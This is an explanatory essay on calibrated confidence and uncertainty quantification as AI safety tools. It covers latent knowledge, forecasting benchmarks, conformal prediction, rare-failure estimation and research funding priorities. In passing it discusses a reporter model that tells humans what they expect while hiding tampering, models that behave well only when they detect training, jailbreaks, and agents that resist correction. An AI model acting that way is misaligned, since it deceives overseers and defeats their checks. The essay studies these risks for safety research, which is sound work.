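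A human simulator could also pass a test of logical consistency, because a viewer who is 99% sure that the diamond is there is 1% sure that it is gone. Christiano and colleagues considered comparing answers across situations. If two plans are nearly identical and the reporter describes tampering only in the one where people could see it, its answers are suspicious. But a reporter might learn to look consistent to whoever does the comparing. Christiano and colleagues call this counterargument far from watertight, and think some consistency test might make honest answers the easiest to compute. Fluri and colleagues similarly suggest that consistency tests might expose lies, if consistency is easier when telling the truth.

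### Questions that the future will answer

Forecasting tests confidence on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Events settle the answers, so a model gains nothing by predicting what a human marker believes. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, launched a test called FutureEval that scores AI systems on accuracy, calibration and discrimination. The questions must be about the future because a test on past events may leak the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites this problem as a reason to doubt several earlier claims that AI had matched the best humans.

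AI forecasters have since improved quickly. In an earlier round of ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, the best language model had a worse Brier score (0.101) than superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records (0.081), according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so this comparison relies on extrapolation. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

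These results measure accuracy and constrain calibration only loosely. A Brier score of 0.10 is compatible with a root-mean-square calibration error anywhere from 0 to 0.32, because the squared calibration error can make up any share of the score, from none to all of it. A system that matches superforecasters' Brier score could be as well calibrated as they are, or worse calibrated but better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

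There is less direct evidence on calibration, and it is mixed. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2024 system whose calibration came close to that of human crowds. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes AI agents as close to human performance but sometimes too confident. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) had four models forecast and bet on all 104 matches, and found that a model good at calibration, profitable betting or recognizing its own errors was not necessarily good at the other two.

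A model may also get a good forecasting score by copying other forecasts. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where the current price is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had clearly beaten the market price they were given. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment suspects that some entrants look up live prices, though it sells human forecasts and so competes with the entrants. A model that copies the crowd resembles the human simulator. Its confidence is as good as the crowd's, but it has nothing to copy on a question that no crowd has considered.

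Copying market forecasts can't fully explain how well AI systems forecast, because 17 systems provisionally ranked above superforecasters on questions that had no market forecast attached. Software generates these questions from data series, such as economic statistics. But they resolve quickly and have clear answers, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls it an open question whether calibration on such questions extends to vaguer ones about the distant future.

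Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an AI forecaster that put the chance of US respiratory infections halving by 2040 at 7%. Its answer included a warning that the US doesn't routinely track colds, so it may be hard to tell even in 2040 whether infections have halved. If they haven't, that outcome will be consistent with both a 7% forecast and a 30% forecast.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists other kinds of questions where success may not carry over. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. The institute now plans to test forecasts of cause and effect in Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

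Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. This could be due to flawed methods or bad luck. Developments in AI depend on each other, so many wrong forecasts may stem from a single mistake, which even a well-calibrated forecaster occasionally makes.

Testing a system's forecasts can't show whether it will report that people's observations are false. Suppose a model is excellent at predicting what a vault's security camera will show. If someone asks whether the camera will show the diamond tomorrow, the model's confidence will be accurate even when a thief has faked the footage, because the forecast is about what people will see on the camera.

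### Hidden answers and open problems

Researchers can simulate questions whose answers nobody can check by hiding answers they already have. They train a model or a probe on easy questions, measure its confidence on much harder ones, and then compare that confidence with the hidden answers. Hager and colleagues tested their probes this way and got encouraging results.

However, somebody has to know the answers to these hard questions, and the model may have read them. The answer keys are also mostly right, so a model that tracks the truth and one that predicts what experts would say do equally well. A better experiment would use questions that ordinary markers get wrong and the researchers know to be wrong:

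1. Train the model's confidence on ordinary markers' verdicts about easy questions, where they are reliable.
2. Ask for its confidence on popular misconceptions that those markers would accept.
3. Check whether its confidence follows the facts or the markers.

High confidence in the misconceptions would suggest that the model is a human simulator. Low confidence would be encouraging, but the model might still be simulating a better-informed human, as in the vault example.

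The same test could apply to a probe. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) looks for patterns in a model's activations that indicate the truth even when its output is false. A probe that found such patterns could bypass the reporter, but researchers would still have to train it on cases with known answers and hope that the patterns meant the same thing in cases nobody can check.

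Unsolved mathematics could test a model's confidence on questions that nobody can yet answer. The model would record its confidence that each of many conjectures is true, and software would later check any proof or counterexample. No person would have to judge the answers, but the conjectures that mathematicians settle first tend to be the easier ones. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to each of 200 conjectures, and after five years 36 have been proved and 4 disproved. Its confidence was accurate on those 40, but the other 160 are still open, possibly because they differ in ways that also make the model's confidence unreliable.

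### Whether self-knowledge generalises

Optimists reply that a model that has learned to report its confidence on questions people can check may also do so on questions they can't. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight. The predictor already has to represent the situation, so the most natural way for the reporter to answer may be to translate that representation into words. A reporter that simulates a human's answers seems more complicated, because it needs a model of how people reason, while a translator needs only a way to look up each fact. If training favours simpler solutions, it should favour the translator.

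"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" then explains how this advantage could disappear. A more capable predictor may represent the world in less familiar terms, perhaps as the positions of atoms instead of diamonds and thieves. Translating what it knows into human terms then becomes more complicated, but simulating a human doesn't. The argument from simplicity is therefore stronger for today's models than for the much more capable systems whose answers people would be least able to check. A language model may also already contain most of what a human simulator needs, because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

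Optimists can also argue that the vault is a worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one situation in which it fails, but describing one doesn't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Some optimists expect that people will never have to trust such a system without help, because weaker AI systems could break hard questions into parts that people can check. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

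So far, models' ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones has carried over to new subjects better than their calibration has. This gives the optimists some support, at least on questions fairly similar to those in training. But the answer keys in those experiments were nearly always right, so a human simulator, which predicts what people would judge correct, would have done just as well.

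## Average calibration and the rare disaster

Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions for a company and gives each one 99% confidence. It makes 100 mistakes, so it is right 99% of the time and its calibration error is zero. But 100 of the actions are irreversible, such as deleting records or wiring money abroad, and the agent gets 60 of those wrong.

| Actions | Number | Stated confidence | Mistakes | Actually right |
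|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 100 | 99% | 60 | 40% |
| All others | 9,900 | 99% | 40 | 99.6% |
| Total | 10,000 | 99% | 100 | 99% |

A manager who trusted the confidence would expect one mistake among the irreversible actions, but there would be 60. At 99% confidence, the escalation rule sends an action to a human only if a mistake would cost more than 100 times as much as a review, but at the real success rate of 40%, a review is worthwhile once a mistake costs about 1.7 times as much.

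### Calibration within groups

The obvious remedy is to measure calibration separately for each group of actions that matters. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.59 for the irreversible actions and 0.006 for the rest. The company has to look at both figures, because their average, weighted by the number of actions, is only 0.012 and would seem excellent. It can then change the stated confidence to 40% for the irreversible actions and 99.6% for the rest. Multicalibration, a more demanding version, requires calibration within each of many overlapping groups.

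This works only for groups that somebody has thought of. The company knows which actions are irreversible, but it may not know that the agent also fails whenever a customer's records are in two currencies. Adding more groups as a precaution soon leaves too little data in each. Ten yes-or-no features split 10,000 actions into 1,024 groups of about ten each. An agent that is right 99% of the time has a 90% chance of completing ten actions without a mistake, but one that is right only 95% of the time still has a 60% chance, so a clean record in such a group is weak evidence that the agent is reliable there. Rare kinds of action have the least data, however much harm their mistakes do.

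### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, which MIRI's researchers rejected and the KnowNo robots used, turns any model's predictions into ranges or sets with a guaranteed hit rate. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who wants to tell a patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. With a target of 95%, a well-known version works as follows:

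1. Fit a model to some of the past patients.
2. Use it to predict the results of the others, say 99 of them, and note the size of each error.
3. Rank the errors from smallest to largest and take the 95th. Suppose it is 6 points.
4. Give each new patient a range of 6 points either side of the model's prediction. If the model predicts a fall of 12 points, the doctor says 6 to 18.

If the new patient resembles the others, the model's error for that patient is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This holds even for a poor model, but it requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the patients, including the new one, is equally likely. The data stop being exchangeable if the clinic starts to receive sicker patients, or if a company gives its agent a new kind of task.

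The 95% is also an average over patients. Barber and colleagues point out that the doctor's ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right for more than 95% of everyone else. If patients under 25 were 4% of the total, 99% coverage of the others would be enough.

Patients would prefer a range with a 95% chance of being right for someone exactly like them. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data, unless its ranges are infinitely wide on average. Measurements such as weight vary continuously, so no past patient matches the new one exactly. Unless the doctor assumes that similar patients respond similarly, the new patient's response could be anything, and only a range that includes every possible response is safe.

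Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to get this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. The ranges then miss 0.5% of patients, and even if all of those patients belong to one group of 10%, they are only 5% of that group. Barber and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the data's distribution, no method can do substantially better.

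For the irreversible actions, which are 1% of the total, the crude method needs 99.95% coverage overall. With fewer than 1,999 held-out examples, the formula requires an error larger than any on the list, so the range becomes infinite. If errors follow a bell curve, a 99.95% range is only 78% wider than a 95% range, which may be tolerable. The range widens much more if errors are usually small but occasionally enormous.

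Groups fixed in advance are easier to handle. Barber and colleagues describe a method that calculates the range needed for each group a patient belongs to and uses the widest. The ranges stay reasonable if the collection of groups is simple compared with the amount of data, so the company could get useful coverage for its irreversible actions. If the collection includes almost any combination of cases, the crude method is again about the best available. Bayesian harm bounds don't need exchangeable data, but they do assume that the true theory is among those considered.

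### Whether a system can learn to recognise the unfamiliar

Exchangeability would matter less if a system could flag every input unlike its training data and leave it to a human. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when this is possible. Their learner is trained only on familiar examples, then must sort new familiar inputs into the right classes and flag unfamiliar ones. They call the task learnable if a single method, given enough training data, can perform as close as one likes to the best detector available to it in every situation under consideration.

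If familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, telling them apart is not learnable except in trivial cases. For example, an app trained on photographs of edible mushrooms may be shown a poisonous species that it has never seen and that sometimes looks identical to an edible one. The app makes the fewest mistakes by accepting the ambiguous photographs if 1% of them show the poisonous species, and by flagging them if 60% do. The training photographs contain no poisonous mushrooms, so the app can't learn from them which case applies.

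The task can be impossible even without any overlap. In ordinary classification, limiting the complexity of a model's rules normally ensures that it can learn the task with enough data, but Fang and colleagues proved that this doesn't hold here. They found that plain, fully connected neural networks can learn the task without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs of a fixed size meet that condition, but there are so many possible photographs that the result doesn't guarantee that a realistic amount of data is enough.

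Detecting unfamiliar images is more feasible when a developer works with a limited number of known datasets, or when the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the training images in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that no one should expect a single algorithm to work everywhere. The extended version of their paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar limits for AUROC, so requiring only a ranking of inputs by familiarity doesn't avoid these limits.

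Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that OOD detection works reasonably well in practice and that the theory is too pessimistic. They use a weaker definition of learnability, under which the amount of data needed may vary from case to case, and several of the negative results become positive. This is somewhat reassuring, but under the weaker definition a developer may not know in advance whether it has enough data. Detectors are a sensible defence against plainly strange inputs, but they are least dependable against dangerous inputs that look ordinary.

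### When something searches for the errors

Average figures describe cases that arrive more or less at random, and they can mislead badly when cases are selected by their scores. Suppose an AI always chooses the plan with the highest rating. The plans are all worth 50 points, and the ratings are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Plans searched | Average rating of the chosen plan | True value |
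|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 65 | 50 |
| 100 | 75 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 82 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 89 | 50 |

The more plans an AI searches, the more it overrates the one it picks, even though its rating of each plan is unbiased. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Charlie Steiner's worry about AI systems that search for highly rated plans is an instance of it.

A known remedy for the curse is to discount high ratings by the amount that is likely to be luck. In this example, the right discount would bring every rating back to 50. Working out the discount from experience requires knowing how plans with very high ratings turn out, but only about two of the 10,000 plans would be rated above 85.

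Discounting also fails if the search maximizes a different measure from the one whose calibration was checked. Suppose 10,000 plans each have a 99% safety rating and exactly 100 are unsafe, so the ratings are perfectly calibrated. Safe plans earn 100 on average, and unsafe ones earn 130 because they skip costly precautions. Profits within each group have a standard deviation of 10. If the AI picks the most profitable plan, that plan will be unsafe more than 99% of the time. The 99% rating is accurate for a plan drawn at random, but choosing by profit favors the unsafe plans.

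People who want to misuse a system also search for its weaknesses. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that inputs which are very rare in training can become much more likely when an adversary chooses them, as with jailbreaks. If ordinary users trigger a weakness once in ten million prompts, an attacker who has found it can trigger it every time. Chen and colleagues want to replace average-case benchmarks of confidence methods with worst-case tests that deliberately confront the methods with confident hallucinations. Such tests would be more informative about attacks, though testers can only include the weaknesses they find.

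### What a clean test record allows

Before releasing a system, a developer might run 3,000 tests and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean record in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce one at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate still allowed | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
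|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying the risk of AI agents, traces bounds of this kind to 1934 and notes that demonstrating very small failure rates takes very many trials.

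*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves this point formally. For any limit on the number of independent tests, there is a harm rate below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. A stricter judge can help because it also counts borderline answers, which raises the rate to a level that tests can measure. But the developer then has to assume that borderline answers and disasters are correlated.

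Published results often don't fit the formula. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected reports by AI developers. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic's was a count of tasks, each attempted 30 times. Three thousand clean attempts at one task would support a bound for that task only. If a report gives 0% without the number of tests, readers can't calculate a bound or be sure that the count was exactly zero before rounding.

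The bound also assumes that testers know which failure they are looking for. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, estimate the chance that the next session will reveal a new type of failure. They build on the Good–Turing estimator from 1953, which divides the number of types seen only once by the number of observations. If 2,000 sessions with a coding agent have produced 40 types of failure, six of them only once, the chance that the next session reveals a new type is about 6 in 2,000, or 0.3%. Kalai and colleagues' argument about birthdays that appear once in the training text has the same form.

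A developer who keeps checking such a figure and stops when it looks good will be misled by luck. Li and colleagues construct an upper bound that stays valid whenever the developer decides to stop. On records of real coding sessions, it was tighter than simpler bounds based on the same estimator. The bound has to come from the data, because without data there could always be many failure types still to appear. It assumes that test sessions resemble real use or differ from it in a known way. It also treats every new failure type alike, so a 0.3% chance of a new type might be a 0.3% chance of a misnamed file or of a deleted database.

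### Estimating rates too small to count

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate a failure rate without waiting for failures to occur. Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, tested methods for estimating how often random input makes a small language model, with one to four layers, produce a particular token. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times to find the true rates, and chose tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few to expect even one example by chance.

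The most successful approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the event is common, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose one in ten inputs from the altered distribution causes the event, and those inputs are 100,000 times more common there than in ordinary use. The event's ordinary rate is then 1/10 × 1/100,000, or one in a million.

Importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that causes the event, so Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from the model's activations. Their main version splits the activations into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent and recombines them in every possible pairing, so that 65,536 samples yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling. They still consider the approach promising because it might reveal a rare behaviour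 without anyone finding what triggers it. That would be necessary with a model that behaves well only while it detects that it is in training. So far the evidence covers only tiny models and single tokens, and they acknowledge that the behaviours people worry about involve long outputs or actions in the world.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to models that people use. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. The model complied with 1.6% of them when it gave its single most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74.0% when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

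An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and with so many samples, even rare errors by the judge could inflate the result. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to give a harmful answer to about 63% of requests. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms can't explain most of Llama's 74% unless they are far more common for Llama's answers.

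To avoid taking 10,000 samples, Angell and colleagues adjust the model's activations to make an unsafe copy, sample from the copy, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original was to write it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original directly, and they estimated a rate of about one unsafe answer in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that an innocent rewording of a request could change the rate of unsafe answers by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to real use.

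Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of queries to forecast the risk in a much larger one. For each test query they measure the probability that the model gives a particular harmful output, such as instructions for making chlorine gas. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, so they fit a line to the ten highest and extend it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all tests of the riskiest query, their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

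A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is useful for deciding what to fix first, but a forecast of one in 10,000 could mean a true rate of one in 1,000. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolation over at most three orders of magnitude, and going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones would take six. They expect the method to work over that range, though checking would be prohibitively expensive. They also drew test and deployment queries from the same source, so their tests did not cover attackers who adapt to the model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports a similar limit for OpenAI's simulations of deployment, which lose resolution once a behaviour is rare enough.

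### Low stakes and high stakes

How much all this matters depends on how much harm a single mistake can do. Paul Christiano, who advised Wu and Hilton's project, distinguishes low-stakes settings, where any small number of decisions matters little and so people care only about how the system performs over a long period, from high-stakes settings, where one bad decision can be a catastrophe.

Average-case tools such as ordinary calibration are enough in low-stakes settings, where someone notices each mistake, undoes it and uses it to retrain the system. Only average performance matters there. Suppose each of the 40 mistakes among the agent's 9,900 reversible actions costs $500 to fix, and a review costs $50. The mistakes cost $20,000, while reviewing all the reversible actions would cost $495,000, so the company should let the agent take them without review. Reviewing all 100 irreversible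 actions would cost only $5,000.

The same approach doesn't work for a behaviour that must never happen. Wu and Hilton point out that a system may handle many more inputs in use than it did in training, so training can't be relied on to make the behaviour rare enough. A company can tolerate this if a person can review every irreversible action beforehand, but not if its system has to act within seconds or thousands of times an hour.

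Whether an error is reversible also depends on someone noticing it while it is still easy to undo. A wrong price on a website is a low-stakes mistake if staff correct it within the hour. An AI programmer's code changes can each be reversed, but if a few of them together create a hidden vulnerability, the company may find out only after someone has exploited it.

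## Why researchers rank this work differently

Researchers who agree about the evidence can still disagree about how much money and talent the field should devote to uncertainty quantification. Their answers depend on which harms they fear most, what else the money could pay for, and who would do the work without that funding.

### The 2022 ratings

In their 2022 posts, Woodside and Hendrycks rated twelve research areas by how much they could help reduce existential risk, giving each area one to three dots for importance, for neglectedness and for tractability. A more neglected area has fewer people working on it, so one more researcher makes more difference, and further work on a more tractable area is more likely to produce progress.

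| Area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Some of their reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable uncertainty | 2 | 1 | 2 | many people already work on it and are making progress |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 | it bears on many other problems, but progress is slow |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 | deceiving people would be far harder for an honest model, and the area was new |

"Interpretable uncertainty" is their name for calibrated confidence that people can understand. They guessed that about three times as many people worked on it as on anomaly detection. They didn't add up the dots, but interpretable uncertainty had five in total, tied with transparency research for the fewest of the twelve areas. It was also one of three areas with fewer than three dots for importance.

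They did see a use for uncertainty quantification beyond preventing accidents. If an AI pursues a model of human values, and that model is suitably unsure about unsettled moral questions, the AI is less likely to push hard towards an outcome of doubtful worth. They also noted the objection that calibrated confidence helps operators and inspectors but doesn't make the system itself less dangerous.

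The neglectedness ratings are out of date. About 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022, according to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), and only a few of them studied honesty. Woodside and Hendrycks expected that to change soon, and it did, with later work on lie benchmarks, deception probes and trained confessions. Honest AI now deserves at most two dots for neglectedness. Interpretable uncertainty still deserves only one, since developers now compete on public tests of abstention. Its importance has probably risen, because a confidence estimate can now determine whether an agent's action goes ahead, as well as how far a reader trusts an answer.

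Ren and colleagues set out the usual arguments for and against most areas of safety research, but skipped this for calibration because people had debated it less. They wrote that most arguments against it are that it is too easy or not important enough. Since a tractable problem is a good one to work on, easiness counts against calibration only if somebody else will solve the problem anyway. And only average calibration on familiar tasks is easy.

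### How a 2025 survey ranked it

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025, each rating only the areas they knew. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents said how far they agreed with two statements:

- Solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage.
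- An extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average answers to get a score out of 25, and ranked the 76 areas that had enough ratings.

| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Score | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming and persuasion | 3 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
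| Uncertainty quantification | 35 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 14.06 | 4 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 39 | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 | 8 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 45 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 | 12 |

A middling rank from four people is weak evidence. If one of them had scored uncertainty quantification one point higher on both questions, it would have tied for 19th place, and one point lower on both would have put it 50th. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional.

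The ranking also depends on the formula. Respondents considered eliciting latent knowledge more important than uncertainty quantification, but it ranks lower because they doubted that $10 million and two years would achieve much. A funder with more money and time would reverse the order even if they agreed with every rating.

The survey's category is also narrow. It falls under robustness and covers ensembles, conformal prediction and Bayesian estimates of a model's confidence. A monitor that passes doubtful cases to a human would more naturally fall under the oversight of agents, which ranked fourth. A measure of what a model believes would likewise fall under eliciting latent knowledge.

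The architectures in the last row include AI systems with safety guarantees from Bayesian oracles, the approach that Bengio and colleagues favour. This area ranked 45th by average rating, but it divided the experts more than any other. Its ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points on the five-point scale, so some experts thought the work vital and others thought it close to worthless.

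### What funders ask for

Recent funding calls and research agendas favour work on deception and monitoring. When they include uncertainty, it is usually about rare behaviour or the whole world. O'Brien and colleagues describe a call that closed in April 2025, in which Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, planned to spend $40 million across 21 areas. Two of these were experiments on models that fake agreement with their developers' aims, and tests of whether models can hide dangerous behaviour.

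AISI made probabilistic methods a research priority for its Alignment Project, but a better confidence score for an ordinary chatbot would not obviously fit any of the three approaches it lists.

Anthropic looks for work that developers will find useful in preventing catastrophes, such as mass loss of life or permanent loss of human control. Its list of such work includes confidence as part of a method for other goals. For example, when human feedback contains errors that a model could learn to exploit, Anthropic suggests training only on cases where people are very confident that the feedback is right.

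The largest sum for uncertainty-based safety work is probably the 300 million Canadian dollars that LawZero received in September 2026. It is several times the size of the Open Philanthropy call, but it went to one organisation with one design. Governments that wanted to back uncertainty as a safety tool funded a new kind of AI, the approach that split the experts in the survey.

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a map of the field's research agendas, lists 34 papers on testing what models can do, 13 on their ability to work autonomously and 11 on their awareness of themselves and their situation. It also counts 24 agendas that could address the difficulty of specifying human values and six that could address the tendency of goal-directed systems to resist correction, which is the problem in the off-switch game. The counts are rough because the compilers spent only about two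 hours on each entry.

### Two literatures called safety

Peer-reviewed research gives nearly the opposite picture. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) sorted 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed and all found by November 2023, into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning corrupted or unusual data, and one of its most cited papers offers a basic method for detecting misclassified and unfamiliar inputs. The smallest group dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as agents that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction.

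The search method explains some of this. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for words beginning with "robust", which favours research on noisy data, and they left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the work on deception appears. Still, hundreds of researchers have published work on reliability and described it as safety research.

A doctoral student in statistics encountered this divide in 2026. The student was trying to make Bayesian methods practical for large neural networks, and had assumed this was safety research because it would help systems detect when they might be wrong. But the student found that the current safety literature covered alignment, control, cybersecurity, dangerous capabilities, deception and misuse, and contained almost nothing about uncertainty. In a post about this, the student also asked why nobody checks whether the tools used to evaluate AI models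 can detect when their own results are unreliable.

Both complaints are overstated. Several groups have measured the calibration of guard models and AI judges, and anomaly detection appears in many safety agendas. But the student's impression is easy to understand, because machine learning journals cover calibration far more than writing about catastrophic risk does.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want a definition of safety broad enough for both groups. They argue that equating safety with existential risk excludes people who do relevant work, misleads the public about what the field does, and makes people who doubt those risks resist safety measures in general. The best reply is that a label this broad would no longer help funders choose between projects. If any gain in reliability counts as safety, funders could spend money meant for neglected dangers on improvements that customers already want.

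### What the rankings depend on

Researchers disagree mainly over whether to worry more about accidents or about AI systems that cause harm deliberately. Those who worry more about deliberate harm, such as Shah and colleagues, rank work on calibrated confidence low. Supporters can answer that an accident can easily pass the survey's threshold of 100 deaths, and that monitors also need good confidence estimates. Sceptics can accept both points and still prefer work on deception, because engineers have long experience of preventing accidents but very little of dealing with machines that try to evade their controls.

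How researchers rank uncertainty research also depends on when they expect dangerous systems. Those who expect them within two or three years need tools that fit existing models, so they rank calibrating a monitor above building a Scientist AI from scratch, which may not be finished in time. Those who expect slower progress have time for longer projects, and they also expect many more years of ordinary accidents before dangerous systems arrive.

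Rankings also depend on whether someone else would do the work. Researchers who expect companies to do it anyway, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, will rank it low. The best counterargument is that a failure on a rare or unfamiliar task may not affect sales until after it has caused harm, so companies may have too little reason to prevent it.

Some researchers doubt that academic methods will reach the most advanced models. Many experiments on training and probing confidence used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the student considered cost the biggest barrier to Bayesian methods. A university group may therefore perfect a technique that no leading developer adopts. O'Brien and colleagues recommend subsidised access to leading models, which would help. Cost is a much weaker objection to some methods, since a developer can copy a better reward formula from a paper, and outsiders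 can test a model's stated confidence without seeing its internals.

### Whether partial protection is worth having

Nobody claims that confidence estimates would catch every failure, so their value depends on what incomplete protection is worth. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, make the case for it with "nines of reliability". A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three:

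Nines = −log₁₀(chance of failure)

For most products, there is a point beyond which more reliability is hardly worth the cost. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that this doesn't hold when a failure could be a catastrophe from which humanity can't recover. If the chance of one is 1% a year, the average wait before it happens is about 100 years, and at 0.1% it is about 1,000 years. Each further tenfold cut in risk makes the wait ten times longer, so the returns to reliability don't fall off steeply.

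They also reject the demand that every project directly prevent a specific disaster. Accidents in complex systems usually have many causes, and operators tired of false alarms can be one of them. A better detector reduces that fatigue and adds another layer of defence. If it catches half of the dangerous actions that other safeguards miss, it halves the harm that gets through.

Sceptics reasonably answer the argument about nines by saying that extra reliability helps little unless it reduces the largest risk. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1% from deliberate deception and 0.1% from accidents, eliminating accidents would cut the total only from about 1.1% to 1%, and lengthen the average wait for a catastrophe from about 91 years to 100. Layered safeguards also fail together if an adversary looks for actions that pass all of them.

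Some sceptics give partial protection no credit because they expect a far more intelligent system to defeat any incomplete defence. If they are right, confidence scores are worthless, but so are imperfect lie detectors and most other current safety research. The only remaining options would be designs that aim to remove a system's bad goals, or not building such systems.

### Two researchers with the same facts

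Suppose two researchers, Ines and Viktor, each advise a funder who can pay for one of three projects of equal cost. They agree on what each project would achieve:

- Better confidence estimates for agents would cut harm from honest mistakes by 10% and do nothing about deception.
- Better lie detection would cut harm from deception by 4% and do nothing about mistakes.
- A separate monitor that knows when it is unsure would cut harm from mistakes by 5% and harm from deception by 3%.

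Researchers disagree about where serious harm will come from and what companies will do if a project isn't funded. Each researcher values a project by multiplying the share of all expected harm it would prevent by the chance that nobody else would do the work, and all of these numbers are invented.

| | Ines | Viktor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harm from mistakes | 70% | 10% |
| Share of harm from deception | 30% | 90% |
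| Chance that companies improve confidence estimates anyway | 40% | 80% |
| Chance that companies improve lie detection anyway | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that companies build the monitor anyway | 20% | 20% |
| **Harm prevented by confidence estimates** | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| **Harm prevented by lie detection** | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| **Harm prevented by the monitor** | 3.5% | 2.6% |

Ines ranks confidence estimates first and lie detection last, and Viktor does the reverse. They already agree on the effects of calibration, so more experiments on it wouldn't settle their disagreement.

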